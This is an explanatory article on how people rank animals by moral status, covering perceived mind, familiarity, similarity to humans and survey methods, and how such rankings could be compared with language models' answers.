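# How language models' rankings of animals by moral status compare with human surveys

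## Moral status, perceived mind and familiarity, and how each is measured

Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests count for its own sake. Most people grant animals some moral status, but few grant the same amount to a dog, a chicken and a wasp. Psychologists study how people rank animals by asking them to rate species or choose between them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also rank some species above others when given the same questions. Comparing the human and model rankings means checking whether the species come in the same order, whether the gaps between them are the same size, and whether the same factors move a species up or down.

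Dogs and pigs show why perceived mind and familiarity need separate attention. Gradidge (2022), in *The Effect of Species on Perceptions of Animals*, calls them a natural "matched pair" because both are sociable four-legged mammals of roughly similar size, with comparable skill at navigation, memory and learning. Yet about a third of British households keep a dog, while British slaughterhouses killed 941,000 pigs in June 2022 alone. Ignorance of pigs does not fully explain the difference. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, describe meat-eaters who grant that a pig is about as intelligent as a dog but still insist that dogs have a special moral status. A species' moral rank evidently need not follow from how intelligent people think it is. However, intelligence is only part of a mind, and the same people may still think that a dog feels more.

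### Status, sentience and what people perceive

A being has moral status if there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains. A farmer who treats a sick cow only because sick cows give less milk is not acting for the cow's sake. Psychologists often use "moral standing" or "moral concern" for much the same thing, but their surveys record what status people give an animal, whereas philosophers ask what status it has. The rankings compared here, whether from people or language models, all record the status given to animals.

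Sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Whether a crab is sentient is a fact about crabs, though it may be hard to establish. Perceived mental capacity is how much mind a person or a model attributes to a species, which can be too much or too little. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, a study of chatbots, Banks and Li (2026) treat mind perception as an interpretation that has its own effects, whether or not the thing perceived has a mind.

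The difference matters for any charge of speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, allow that some people may value pigs less than dogs because they underestimate pigs' minds. Such people are mistaken about minds but may not be prejudiced about species. That mistake can't explain why someone who judges the two minds equal still values the pig less. Both would rank the pig below the dog, so telling them apart requires knowing what mind each attributes to the pig. Surveys usually can't settle whose perception is correct, because studies of perceived animal minds have generally had no objective standard of accuracy, as Leach, Sutton and colleagues point out in introducing a set of memory experiments. If a model attributes more feeling to fish than people do, the disagreement doesn't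 show which is wrong.

Familiarity is how well a person says they know a species, through contact or knowledge. Researchers measure it differently. *Animal Images Database* (Possidónio, Graça and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the level or frequency of contact in daily life, including contact through the media. Lions are therefore familiar to most city-dwellers, though few have been near one. Gradidge includes the quality of contact as well as the quantity.

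### Experience and agency

Much of the research on perceived mind relies on a distinction from an online survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They presented thirteen characters with photographs and short descriptions. Three were animals: a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee. The others were God, a sociable robot, a dead woman, the respondent, and other humans from a seven-week fetus to healthy adults, including a man in a persistent vegetative state. Each respondent chose one of 18 mental capacities or six personal judgements and compared the characters on it two at a time. For each of the 78 possible pairs, the respondent marked a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle and "much more this one" at each end. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

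The researchers then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. Using principal components analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measures into a few, they found two factors, which they called experience and agency. Experience is the part of perceived mind that concerns feeling, and it included eleven capacities, among them hunger, fear and pleasure. Agency is the part that concerns thinking, planning and self-control, and it included the other seven. A capacity's loading is its correlation with a factor. Pain, a typical experience capacity, loaded 0.89 on experience and 0.41 on agency, while self-control loaded 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency.

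Experience and agency correlated with different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, the characters' scores correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. When they asked which would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the scores correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. They connected agency with being a moral agent, who can do right or wrong, and experience with being a moral patient, whom others can wrong. An animal's moral status concerns how others may treat it, so on this account experience should be a stronger driver of the ranking than agency, where a driver is any factor that moves a species up or down. However, wanting to save a character from destruction correlated with both factors.

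The study provides limited evidence about animals because its correlations are based on thirteen characters, only three of which are animals. Respondents read that the dog was Charlie, a springer spaniel and "a beloved member of the Graham family", while the frog got a few lines of natural history about ponds and vegetation. Comparing their ratings therefore can't separate the effect of species from that of having a name and a home. The two dimensions also overlap considerably. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%, and capacities such as consciousness and thought loaded almost equally on both. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, note that other researchers have found a single dimension of perceived mind, or three. Experience and agency are best treated as a useful way to divide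 questions about a species, since the number of dimensions is still disputed.

### Four ways to obtain a ranking

The most common method is the rating scale. Possidónio and colleagues gave each of 509 Portuguese participants twelve photographs, drawn at random from a set of 120 animals, to rate from 1 to 7 on eleven dimensions. These included familiarity, capacity to think, capacity to feel, how acceptable it is to kill the animal for human consumption, and feelings of care and protection. Because the same people give both the moral ratings and the ratings of their possible drivers for the same animals, researchers can test which drivers predict the moral ratings. However, rating scales don't make respondents choose between animals, so someone can give every species a 7. People may also use the scale differently, giving different numbers to the same opinion.

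Small choices of wording also change what a rating measures. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, asked participants which of two types of being they personally liked more, and separately which should matter more morally "from a purely ethical perspective", because they suspected that the answers could differ. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020), in *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, used two scales for the same judgements, one running from "much less than a typical animal" to "much greater", the other from "not at all" to "very much". The relative scale spreads the answers out, but it doesn't measure how much the typical animal matters. The pairwise scores of Gray and colleagues have the same limit, because they place the frog in relation to twelve other characters and don't measure how much mind people perceive in it in absolute terms.

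A forced choice makes the respondent pick one of two outcomes. In the dilemmas used by Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. One holds humans and the other holds dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave language models the same dilemmas, with one human against 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals, and one animal against the same numbers of humans. Both people and models could also answer "can't decide", so the choice was not strictly forced. This method shows whom respondents prioritize when interests conflict, which ratings can hide. With one individual on each side, it shows which one respondents favor but not how strongly.

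Asking people whom they would save also does not isolate moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons to save it. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is much less bad for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. Someone who agrees could give a human and a rabbit the same moral status and still save the human, because the human would lose more by dying. A choice between relieving two equal pains would avoid this difficulty, but only if the respondent believed the pains were equal.

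The most direct way to measure how far apart people place two species in moral status is to ask for an exchange rate, such as how many chickens are worth one human. These ratios can be checked for consistency. For example, a respondent who equates one human with 10 pigs, and one pig with 5 chickens, should equate one human with 50 chickens. But many people have never thought in such numbers, and some say no number of chickens would be enough, which can't be included in an average. If the researcher takes the mean, one reply of a billion will also outweigh a hundred replies of 50. Respondents may also interpret "worth" differently unless the question specifies lives or days of suffering. Forced choices with varying numbers give a rougher estimate of the exchange rate. A person who saves one human over 10 dogs, but 100 dogs over one human, has a rate between 10 and 100 dogs per human.

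The remaining method is to observe behaviour. Caviola and colleagues tested whether attitudes to species predict donations, time given to help animals, and food choices. The equivalent for a model is what it does as an agent when a task, such as planning a menu or booking an outing, includes options that are better or worse for animals. Behaviour has consequences that an answer on a scale lacks, and it can show when people act differently from what they say. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret. A shopper may buy pork because it is cheap, and an agent may order it because the user asked for dinner without mentioning pigs. Some measures fall in between. Caviola and Capraro asked participants how they would divide $100 between a charity for dogs and one for pigs, which resembles a donation but is still a survey answer.

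### What a model's answer is evidence of

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The text includes recipes, veterinary manuals, hunting forums and tracts on animal rights, and the trained network can continue any of them in the same style. In post-training, they train it further to behave as an assistant, typically with examples of good replies and then by rewarding the replies that human raters, or another model applying written guidelines, prefer. The model learns many people's ways of writing about pigs in pretraining, and post-training makes it far more likely to use some of them than others when a user asks a question.

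When a person circles 5 on a survey, researchers assume, with the usual reservations, that she already had an attitude and that it has some bearing on what she buys and eats. A model's 5 is sampled from a set of probabilities over possible next words, which depend on the whole prompt, including the wording of the options. Jotautaitė and colleagues put every item to each model 50 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and asked again whenever the reply was invalid. The spread of those replies reflects one model's probabilities under one prompt, while the spread in a human sample reflects disagreement between people. The researchers also assumed that the published scales were in the models' training data. If so, a model may simply reproduce the answer that looks ethical. A survey item does show what a model tells a user who asks that question in those words. There is more reason to call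 the answer something like an attitude if it stays the same when the question is reworded and fits what the model does in other tasks.

### Agreement in order, in level and in cause

Suppose that people and two models rate the moral status of three species from 0 to 100. All the numbers here are invented.

| Invented ratings | Dog | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Model A | 70 | 65 | 60 |
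| Model B | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Model A has rank agreement with people because it puts the species in the same order. A rank correlation, which measures how closely two orders match, would be perfect. But the gap between dog and chicken is 60 points in people's ratings and only 10 in Model A's, and the order alone would not show that Model A rates the three species almost equally. Model B also has level agreement, because it gives each species about the same value as people do, so the gaps match too.

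Driver agreement means that the same factors, with similar weights, produce both rankings, and the table cannot show whether Model B has it. Suppose people and Model B both score the dog 90, the pig 60 and the chicken 30 on perceived mind, and give the same three scores on familiarity (for the model, some counterpart of familiarity in text). People's moral rating is 0.2 times mind plus 0.8 times familiarity, while Model B's is 0.8 times mind plus 0.2 times familiarity. Because each species has the same score on both factors, both formulas give 90, 60 and 30. If new research then raises the pig's mind score to 90 for both, people's rating of the pig rises to 66 and Model B's rises to 84, so the ratings no longer match.

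Conversely, a model might weigh mind and familiarity just as people do and still rank animals differently, because it attributes more mind to chickens than people do. Testing whether models and people weigh these factors alike therefore requires separate measures of how each rates a species on mind and familiarity. It also requires either species that rate high on one factor and low on the other, or experiments that change one factor while holding the other constant.

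## How people rank animals by mental capacity

When people rate animals' mental capacities, they usually put mammals first and birds second. Reptiles, amphibians and fish come next, with similar ratings, and most invertebrates come last. Psychologists had observed much of this pattern by the early 1990s. Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli found in 1993 that people attribute more mental abilities to animals that resemble humans, and Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) cite several later studies with the same result.

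The ratings change over time. In *Humans' Perceptions of Animal Mentality*, Rasmussen, Rajecki and Craft (1993) asked 294 students whether it was reasonable to say that a dog, a cat, a bird, a fish and a school-age child had each of 12 mental capacities. The students attributed simple thinking to all five but complex thinking only to the child. In *Public Perceptions of Animal Thinking*, Holmes later repeated the survey with 241 students and 148 members of the public. They attributed more complex thinking to animals than the earlier students had, and rated fish higher too.

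### Mammals, birds and the rest

For *Into the Animal Mind*, Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao (2021) recruited 2,342 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw a picture of one of 36 wild species and rated how capable the animal was of 40 things, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Using factor analysis, a method related to the one Gray and colleagues used, the researchers found that half of these capacities fell into two groups. The cognitive group included solving problems, long-term memory and cooperating with others. The emotive group included guilt, shame, grief and imagination.

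| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Cognitive traits | Emotive traits |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 6.83 | 4.29 |
| Birds | 5.81 | 3.20 |
| Reptiles | 3.93 | 1.79 |
| Amphibians | 3.87 | 1.70 |
| Fish | 3.60 | 1.43 |
| Invertebrates | 4.75 | 1.41 |

Although each participant in this survey rated only one species, mammals received higher average ratings than birds, and birds received higher ratings than all other animals. Reptiles, amphibians and fish did not differ significantly from one another on either group of traits. An animal's class accounted for only 21% of the variance in the cognitive ratings and 23% in the emotive ones. The rest came from differences between species of the same class and between people rating the same species.

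Participants rated all 36 species higher on cognitive than on emotive traits. Callahan and colleagues conclude that the public does not over-attribute feelings to animals, contrary to what critics of anthropomorphism often assume. However, that conclusion depends on which feelings they asked about, and they mostly chose complex emotions such as guilt and remorse over basic ones such as fear and anger.

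People rate animals more highly when asked about suffering. *All is not equal* (Crisante, Burman and Wilkinson, 2024) reports a public survey about different kinds of pet, with 734 complete responses. According to Faunalytics' *Not All Companion Animals Are Seen As Equal*, respondents rated 16 animals, from cats and parrots to goldfish and tarantulas, on memory, learning, intelligence, attachment to their owners and capacity to suffer. The animal classes ranked in the usual order, although fish and amphibians tied on learning, attachment and suffering. Respondents gave every class its highest rating for suffering. People can evidently believe that a goldfish suffers while doubting that it feels shame, so the emotive scores of Callahan and colleagues don't cover all of experience.

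People who work with wild animals rank species in a similar order, with some large exceptions. In *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025), 87 conservation workers of 30 nationalities rated 15 species from 1 (no consciousness) to 7 (consciousness comparable to humans). Chimpanzees averaged 6.6, and elephants and dolphins 6.2. A bird, the raven, came next at 5.7, ahead of wolves and octopuses at 5.5, leopards at 5.2, rats at 4.9 and house sparrows at 4.1. Ball pythons and honeybees averaged 3.3, salmon 3.2, tree frogs 3.1, cockroaches 2.3 and houseflies 2.2.

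Ravens and sparrows belong to the same order of birds, yet their scores differ more than those of leopards and sparrows. Yakhlef and colleagues suggest that ravens and octopuses owe their scores partly to research and popular media about their intelligence. They give several possible reasons why honeybees scored higher than the other insects, including their usefulness to people and their need for protection.

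Invertebrates also departed from the usual order in the American survey, ranking third on cognitive traits. The six invertebrate species included the octopus and three insects that live in colonies (leaf-cutter ants, honeybees and paper wasps), and the cognitive traits included cooperating and helping members of one's own species. The average might well have been lower if the survey had used earthworms, crabs and beetles instead.

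Answers from scientists who study animals follow a similar order. Emory University's *Survey asks researchers how they feel about the feelings of animals* (2024) covers 100 animal behaviour researchers. 98% ascribed emotions to most or all non-human primates, 89% to most or all other mammals and 78% to most or all birds. These are percentages of researchers, so they don't show that any one researcher thinks a bird feels less than a mammal.

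### Uncertainty further down the list

An average rating for an insect leaves out people who say they don't know how to rate it. Rucinque, Souza and Molento (2017), in *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens*, surveyed 395 people in Bogotá, Colombia, and 387 in Curitiba, Brazil. Respondents rated the ability of 11 animals to feel emotions, from 1 (does not feel emotions) to 5 (certainly feels emotions), or answered "I do not know". They rated the human baby highest and the cockroach lowest, but ratings varied so much that those for babies, other mammals and birds did not differ significantly. In Bogotá, 0.8% of respondents answered "I do not know" for the dog, 4.5% for fish and 13.7% for the cockroach. In Curitiba, the figures were 2.1%, 8.8% and 15.2%.

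For *Perception of animal sentience by Brazilian and French citizens*, Tamioso, Rucinque and colleagues (2018) asked the same question of 388 ordinary citizens of Curitiba, 350 of Clermont-Ferrand in France, and 365 Brazilian veterinarians, biologists and animal scientists. The percentages below are for the ordinary citizens only and combine the separate results for men and women.

| Animal | Certainly feels emotions: Curitiba | Certainly feels emotions: Clermont-Ferrand | "I do not know": Curitiba | "I do not know": Clermont-Ferrand |
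|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baby | 91% | 91% | 1% | 2% |
| Dog | 89% | 78% | 1% | 1% |
| Wolf | 75% | 69% | 3% | 4% |
| Cattle | 70% | 61% | 3% | 2% |
| Sheep | 69% | 59% | 3% | 2% |
| Rat | 55% | 47% | 7% | 6% |
| Chicken | 53% | 35% | 6% | 8% |
| Pigeon | 47% | 31% | 11% | 13% |
| Fish | 36% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| Butterfly | 21% | 11% | 27% | 36% |
| Cockroach | 20% | 10% | 27% | 35% |

People become steadily less certain about animals further down the ranking, so a low place means something different from a high one. Almost nobody doubts that dogs have feelings, but opinion on cockroaches is split. In Curitiba, 20% of respondents were certain that cockroaches feel emotions, 19% said they do not, and 27% didn't know. An average of the numerical answers would fall near the middle of the scale, even though few of these people hold a view near the middle.

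The 11 animals came in the same order in both cities when ranked by the share of people who were certain that the animal feels emotions. The shares themselves differed, however. Twice as many people in Curitiba as in Clermont-Ferrand, as a proportion of respondents, were certain that fish feel emotions, and the gap was still 41% to 23% after excluding those who didn't know. Even within Curitiba, 15% of people in one survey and 27% in the other didn't know whether cockroaches feel emotions. A language model could match the order in both cities but not the shares in both, so a claim that a model rates animals at "the human level" has to specify which humans.

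Researchers often call this order a phylogenetic scale, meaning that it follows how closely animals are related to humans. The term fits the order of animal classes better than the order of species within each class. Rats are more closely related to humans than dogs, wolves, cattle and sheep are, but in both cities fewer respondents were certain that rats feel emotions than were certain that those other animals do.

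These samples also leave out most of the world's population. The respondents were mostly internet users, and in the Bogotá and Curitiba survey 95% had at least some higher education. Discover Magazine's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?* describes a broader study of 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults from 33 communities in 15 countries. Most said animals have both thoughts and feelings. However, the interviewers did not distinguish companion, wild and farmed animals, as Faunalytics' *Human Beliefs About Animal Minds* points out, so the study cannot show whether people everywhere rank species in the same order.

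### Dogs and wolves

Dogs descend from wolves and resemble them in body and behaviour, but dogs live with people and wolves do not. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of how an animal's relation to people affects how much mental capacity people attribute to it. In Curitiba, 89% of respondents were certain that dogs feel emotions and 75% that wolves do, compared with 78% and 69% in Clermont-Ferrand. Excluding respondents who did not know narrows the gaps only slightly, to 12 and 7 points. Among Brazilian veterinarians, who presumably know more about both animals than most people do, 90% were certain about dogs and 82% about wolves.

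The gap between dog and wolf is small compared with the gap between dog and chicken, which is 36 points in Curitiba and 44 in Clermont-Ferrand. Wolves also rank above cattle and sheep, so living under human care does not by itself raise an animal's perceived mental capacity. Tamioso and colleagues attribute the dog's score to its familiarity and popularity as a companion, and the wolf's to its similarity to the dog. If they are right, comparing dogs with wolves understates the effect of companionship, because that effect also raises the wolf's score.

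Comparing only dogs and wolves can't show which part of people's relationship with an animal matters. The two species differ in how often people meet them, whether people own them and whether people fear them. Dogs' feelings may also be easier for people to read, in which case some of the gap would reflect better evidence about dogs. Rucinque and colleagues found no significant difference between the two species, so the effect may be too small to appear in every sample.

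### Whether people underrate animal minds

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Callahan and colleagues point out that the public ranks birds below mammals, even though parrots and crows have matched primates on a range of cognitive tests. But there is no objective standard for judging the accuracy of ratings of mind.

*Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring how people revise their beliefs. In the first two studies, 401 meat-eaters and 400 people who ate no meat judged how likely pigs were to have each of 16 capacities, such as empathy, from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). After each judgement, they saw a hint that pigs do or do not have the capacity, which they knew had a two-in-three chance of being right, and then judged again.

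Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer that a consistent person should reach. Someone who starts at 60 and sees a hint that pigs do have empathy should move to 75:

(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

After a hint that pigs lack empathy, the same person's estimate should drop to about 43. Across five studies, the 2,417 participants adjusted their estimates too little after hints that animals have minds and too much after hints that they don't. The bias was weaker for judgements about humans.

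Leach and colleagues conclude that people underestimate animal minds, but they directly measured only how far people adjust their beliefs after a hint. One of the later studies traced the bias to that adjustment, not to how people weighed the evidence. They calculated each benchmark from the participant's own starting point, so someone who began with too high an opinion of pigs could fall short of the benchmark and still think too highly of pigs. The bias also doesn't show that people rank species in the wrong order, which would require it to be stronger for some animals than for others, for example for fish than for dogs.

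### Perceived mind and moral concern

People tend to give more moral status to animals they think have greater mental capacity. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* cites several reviews as evidence that an individual's perceived cognitive capacity correlates with its perceived moral status. Possidónio and colleagues found a similar link for perceived capacity to feel in a study using animal photographs. According to Faunalytics' *Understanding How Humans Perceive Different Animals*, people who thought an animal was more capable of feeling found it less acceptable to kill for food and felt more caring and protective towards it.

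Whether perceived experience or perceived agency better predicts moral concern depends on the harm. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, judgements of how painful it would be to harm a character followed experience much more closely than agency. Agency plays a larger role in judgements about killing. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, participants judged how bad it would be to torture or kill various targets. The more agency they saw in a target, the more they judged killing to be worse than torture, while seeing more experience went with judging torture to be worse. When they judged each harm separately, perceived experience consistently mattered to how severe they thought it was.

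Experience has therefore generally been a better predictor than agency, but agency becomes more important when lives are at stake. People asked whom to save from a sinking boat could rank animals differently from people asked whose pain matters more, even if both groups have the same beliefs about the animals' minds. A language model's ranking could also change with the question.

Researchers can't easily separate experience from agency in surveys of species because people who attribute more of one usually attribute more of the other. In Callahan and colleagues' averages for six classes of animals, cognitive and emotive ratings have a correlation of 0.93, which rises above 0.99 without the invertebrates, although the emotive traits are only a rough stand-in for experience. If moral concern followed either rating among vertebrates, it would appear to follow the other almost as well. Ants and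 bees could be more informative because people may attribute considerable cognitive ability but very little emotion to them.

A correlation across species also can't show that perceived mind causes moral concern. Animals that people credit with rich minds tend to look and behave more like humans, and this similarity might raise ratings of both mind and moral concern. *How children and adults value different animal lives* describes researchers who interpreted children's ranking of animals as a preference for more sentient ones. A preference for animals more similar to humans would have produced the same ranking. Telling the two preferences apart requires animals that differ in perceived sentience but are about equally similar to humans.

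Moral concern may also affect how people judge an animal's mind. People who already care about an animal may look harder for signs of a mind, while those who eat it have a motive to see less of one. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) reports that vegetarians and vegans attribute more mental ability and moral standing to animals than omnivores do. This difference makes the two ratings correlate across respondents but doesn't show which came first.

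A correlation between species averages may also not hold across individual people. Dogs can score higher than chickens on both mind and moral status even if people who see more mind in chickens care no more about them than others do. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle* studied 836 people in four countries and found that moral concern varied substantially with the target, the person judging, and the combination of the two. People therefore differ in which targets they favor as well as in how much concern they show overall, so many individuals' rankings differ from the average ranking.

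Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Possidónio and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that when researchers independently varied an animal's capacity to think and its capacity to feel, each made people more likely to judge the animal worthy of moral consideration. Perceived mind therefore has some effect. It is harder to estimate how much of the gap in moral consideration between a dog and a chicken it explains, because the two also differ in familiarity, appearance and use. Experiments that hold mental capacity equal can show how much of the gap remains.

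## How familiarity and similarity to humans change people's rankings

People may find one animal more familiar or more humanlike than another even when they attribute equal minds to both. There is better evidence that similarity to humans raises an animal's standing than that familiarity does. People tend to feel more protective towards familiar animals, but much of that link disappears once researchers account for how cute the animals seem. Telling people that an animal resembles humans improves their opinion of it, though possibly in part by changing how much mind they attribute to it.

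### What familiarity means in each study

Familiarity can mean contact with an animal, knowledge about it, or recognizing it. Possidónio and colleagues define it as contact but asked participants only to what extent "this animal is familiar", so each person decided what that meant. Gradidge asked how familiar dogs and pigs were "to you". In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) told participants to consider both how much they knew about an animal and how much they had interacted with it.

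Different kinds of familiarity could affect moral concern in different ways. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, and this may happen because they mistake ease of recognition for liking. Pleasant contact with an animal can reduce anxiety about it and increase empathy. Ragusa (2025) writes in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people also often feel more compassion after learning how clever octopuses are, how bees work together or how some fish look after their young. But these are mostly facts about minds and behaviour, so the added compassion may come from seeing more mind in the animal.

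### Ratings of 120 animals

The largest set of ratings that includes familiarity comes from the image database of Possidónio and colleagues, which has 120 photographs of animals from 12 biological categories. About 51 people rated each photograph on eleven dimensions: how positive the animal is, how excited it makes them feel, familiarity, similarity to humans, cuteness, dangerousness, edibility, capacity to think, capacity to feel, how acceptable it is to kill it for human consumption, and desire to care for or protect it. Participants found most of the animals familiar, and only 8% of the photographs, including those of a leech and krill, scored clearly below the middle of the familiarity scale.

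Familiarity correlated with how positive people found the animals (0.46), and with the animals' cuteness (0.39), capacity to feel (0.31), capacity to think (0.22) and similarity to humans (0.14). It also correlated with the desire to care for the animals (0.32), but hardly at all with the acceptability of killing them (0.04).

Because these ratings are correlated, Possidónio and colleagues used two multiple regressions, which estimate how well each rating predicts an outcome when the others are held constant. The weights below are standardized, so a weight of 0.6 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to rise by 0.6 standard deviations.

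| Predictor | Correlation with care | Weight for care | Correlation with acceptability of killing | Weight for acceptability of killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuteness | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Capacity to feel | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Capacity to think | 0.47 | not significant | −0.17 | not significant |
| Similarity to humans | 0.34 | not significant | 0.03 | not significant |
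| Familiarity | 0.32 | not significant | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Dangerousness | −0.14 | not significant | 0.19 | not significant |
| Edibility | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

(In the published table, the correlation of −0.17 appears as positive. The researchers describe it as negative, so the table probably lacks a minus sign.)

Together, the predictors explained 55% of the variance in care and 71% in acceptability of killing. Familiarity did not significantly predict care once the other ratings were held constant. Greater familiarity did predict slightly more acceptance of killing, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity raised moral status. Similarity to humans predicted neither outcome.

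Cuteness was by far the best predictor of how much people wanted to care for an animal. Wanting to care for an animal is partly an emotional response, and cute features, meaning those typical of infants such as a large rounded head, big eyes and a small nose, tend to provoke it. Cuteness was much worse at predicting judgements about killing, which depended mainly on whether people thought of the animal as food.

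The regressions don't rule out an indirect effect of familiarity. Living near cows might lead people to see more feeling in them, and so to care more about them. A regression that holds capacity to feel constant would then attribute the effect to perceived feeling, even though familiarity started it. Gradidge cites earlier research in which people more familiar with animals attributed a wider range of emotions to them. This fits the explanation but could have other causes.

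These results are also hard to use to explain rankings, because the correlations and regressions have one data point for each of the 509 participants rather than one for each of the 120 animals. They therefore mostly show whether people who find animals familiar also care more about animals. Such a link may arise simply because some people give high ratings to everything. The averages for each category are more useful for judging whether people care more about familiar species than unfamiliar ones.

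| Category (average ratings, 1 to 7) | Familiarity | Similarity to humans | Cuteness | Care | Acceptability of killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5.41 | 3.72 | 5.50 | 5.34 | 2.38 |
| Birds | 5.07 | 2.56 | 4.62 | 4.65 | 2.96 |
| Reptiles | 4.56 | 2.17 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 2.21 |
| Insects | 4.54 | 1.71 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Fish | 4.48 | 2.15 | 3.80 | 4.07 | 3.83 |
| Gastropods, such as snails | 4.44 | 1.59 | 2.71 | 3.23 | 3.87 |
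| Bivalves, such as clams | 4.18 | 1.43 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
| Cephalopods, such as squid | 3.97 | 2.10 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| Arachnids | 3.95 | 1.76 | 2.01 | 2.44 | 2.52 |
| Amphibians | 3.84 | 1.76 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 2.09 |
| Crustaceans, such as lobsters | 3.82 | 1.70 | 2.78 | 3.32 | 3.98 |
| Leeches and earthworms | 2.89 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 2.35 |

Across these 12 averages, care has a correlation of 0.82 with familiarity, 0.91 with similarity to humans and 0.99 with cuteness. More familiar categories also tend to be cuter, and holding cuteness constant reduces the correlation between familiarity and care to about 0.1, although 12 categories allow only a rough estimate. Familiarity has almost no correlation with how acceptable people find killing the animals.

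### Familiar animals that rank low

Familiarity alone does not explain which animals people rank highest. In the Portuguese survey, participants felt strongly protective towards both cats and dolphins, though most people meet far more cats than dolphins. They felt little desire to protect flies and mosquitoes, though everyone has come across them. Participants were more familiar with insects as a group than with cephalopods, but cared less about the insects. People also know chickens and cattle well, and many accept killing them for food.

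Dolphins are a weaker counterexample if familiarity includes seeing animals on television. Flies and chickens are harder to explain, because people know them through contact as well as by sight. A supporter of the familiarity account could reasonably reply that only pleasant contact counts, and that most contact with flies is unpleasant. But then the effect would come from the quality of the relationship, which none of the familiarity questions above measured separately.

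Pet owners' responses provide some evidence that a bond with an animal differs from general familiarity. In the same survey, people who currently had a pet found the animals no more familiar than other people did (an average of 4.73 compared with 4.75), but they reported a stronger desire to care for them (4.29 compared with 3.86). Each person rated 12 randomly chosen animals, so having a dog would not have made most of those animals more familiar. People who choose to keep pets may also have cared more about animals to begin with.

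### Separating familiarity from perceived mind

To compare the effects of familiarity and perceived mind, researchers need some familiar animals that people think have little mind and some unfamiliar ones that people think have a lot. Thorat and colleagues showed that such a set can be assembled. They asked 16 students at the University of Trento in Italy to rate 40 animals from 0 to 100 on thoughtfulness, feelings and familiarity. Thoughtfulness covered planning, intentions and abstraction, while feelings covered sensations, empathy and reactions to situations.

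The ratings of thoughtfulness and feelings had a rank correlation of 0.70, about as high as possible given how much the participants disagreed with one another, so the researchers averaged the two into a single score. They then selected 12 of the 40 animals among which this score had a rank correlation of less than 0.13 with familiarity, meaning that how familiar an animal was had almost no relation to how much mind people saw in it.

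Thorat and colleagues chose the animals for a brain-imaging experiment and did not ask about moral concern, so their ratings can't show which factor matters more. A survey of moral status could select animals in the same way, but it would need more raters, since 16 students from one university may not know the same animals as people elsewhere.

### Similarity to humans

*How children and adults value different animal lives* found a very close link between similarity and moral rank. The study asked 152 adults and 241 children aged 6 to 10 to imagine that a human and 18 kinds of animal all had a fatal disease, and to rank them in the order they would give them medicine. Participants also rated each one on qualities including how much it was "like you", how clever and how ugly it was, and how much pain it would feel if someone hit, kicked or stepped on it.

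Across the 18 animals, adults' moral ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to humans, 0.72 with intelligence, 0.69 with pain and 0.60 with attractiveness. Based on the published correlations, similarity still has an estimated correlation of about 0.83 with moral rank when intelligence and pain are held constant. Neither intelligence nor pain has a clear positive link with rank once similarity is held constant.

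People may consider an animal's mind when answering a broad question like "How much is this animal like you?", so the apparent effect of similarity doesn't show that mind is unimportant. In the researchers' best statistical model, adults' judgements of similarity depended mainly on intelligence and capacity for pain. Adults may also have considered emotions or social life, which the survey didn't ask about, or called an animal similar because they already cared about it. The study did not measure familiarity, so some of the apparent effect of similarity could come from how well people know each animal.

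The children's answers suggest that the link between similarity and moral rank need not depend on perceived suffering. Among those aged 6 to 8, moral rank correlated strongly with similarity (0.76) and attractiveness (0.80), but hardly at all with perceived pain (−0.03). However, the children thought larger animals would feel less pain, so they may have been judging how badly a blow would injure an animal rather than whether it can suffer.

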